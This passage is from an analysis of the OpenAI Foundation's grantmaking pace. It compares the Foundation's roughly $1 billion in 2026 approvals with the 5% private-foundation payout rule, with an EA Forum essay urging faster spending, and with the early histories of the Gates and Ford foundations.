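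On that path, the two areas would receive about $670 million in 2027 and $890 million in 2028. If they instead receive $500 million again in each of those years, a ten-year schedule will look much less plausible. The increase from $41 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026 is impressive but a poor guide to later growth, because the Foundation was starting from almost nothing.

### Comparing it with the 5% rule

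The Foundation is a public charity, so it doesn't have to meet the 5% minimum payout for private foundations. Five percent of its $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion, more than eight times what it approved in 2026.

The benchmark is also too high for 2026. Excluding the warrant, 5% of the Foundation's assets is about $7 billion, and almost all of those assets are unsold shares.

A private foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out what it owes for a given year, and assets it held for only part of the year count in proportion. The OpenAI Foundation held its new shares for 65 days of 2025. If this rule had applied to it, it would have owed roughly $1.2 billion for that year, due by the end of 2026. By early December it had approved nearly that much but paid only some of it.

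The comparison becomes much less favourable in 2027. By the end of that year, a private foundation with the same shares would have to pay out at least $7 billion for 2026, and more if it used the higher valuations investors agreed to in 2026. If the Foundation's payments stay near $1 billion, it will be giving away less than 1% of its wealth, which would be hard to explain by saying it is still getting started.

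### Whether the start has been too slow

*$1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Foundation should spend far more quickly, because a charity that expects superintelligent AI soon should plan to spend all its money soon. It calls the $25 billion only "a good start" and says the Foundation should give it away within two years.

That would take $12.5 billion a year. The Gates Foundation, which has about 2,000 staff and 25 years of experience, spends around $9 billion. A team that still described itself as "small" in August 2026 could not carefully choose and supervise grants on that scale. It could give huge sums to a few existing institutions, but they would need time to hire people and start good projects. The essay also appeals to the Foundation's legal commitments and the demands of the attorneys general, but the published terms don't set a pace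 for grants.

The essay's main argument is more convincing than its deadline. Money for AI resilience is most useful before the dangers arrive. A faster warning system for engineered viruses would be little use if it were ready two years after the first attack. Delay matters less for much of the health programme, since an Alzheimer's treatment would still be valuable in 2045, although the wait would harm patients who need it sooner.

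The argument for patience is that new funders make expensive mistakes when they hurry. In March Taylor said the Foundation would "quickly ramp up" but also "build, learn, and refine" its approach, which is reasonable for a first year. If Trefethen learns in 2027 that brain organoids are a poor guide to the disease, it will be better to have spent $100 million on the first round than $5 billion.

Comparison with two older foundations gives some idea of how much time is reasonable. The Gates Foundation took its present form in 2000, with more than $20 billion. Within a year or two it was paying out over $1 billion a year, worth nearly twice as much in today's dollars. It had some advantages over the OpenAI Foundation, including staff from two earlier Gates charities and assets that were much easier to sell. Still, it was giving away about 5% of its assets a year, a far larger share than the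 OpenAI Foundation has given.

The Ford Foundation is a closer match, because its fortune was also in one unlisted company. It received most of its Ford Motor Company stock in the late 1940s and gave fairly modestly for several years. In December 1955, it announced $500 million for private colleges, hospitals and medical schools, a huge sum at the time. It sold its first shares to the public the following month. It could give so much at once because it divided the money among several thousand existing institutions.

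Ford's example supports some patience while the OpenAI Foundation's shares are hard to sell. It also shows that a funder can speed up suddenly if it is willing to support established institutions. The health programme could speed up in a similar way by paying for large clinical trials at university hospitals. Far fewer organisations working on AI model safety could absorb the money, so the Foundation has a better excuse for going slowly there, even though delay may do more harm.

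The amount paid is also an incomplete measure of what the Foundation does for the public. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that people tend to focus on the finances, when it is equally important whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders envisioned. If the Foundation stopped the company from releasing a dangerous model, that might do more good than several billion dollars in grants, but it would not appear in the spending figures. This is a reason to judge the Foundation on both its oversight and its spending, since supervising the company well would not meet the $25 billion commitment the Foundation chose to announce.
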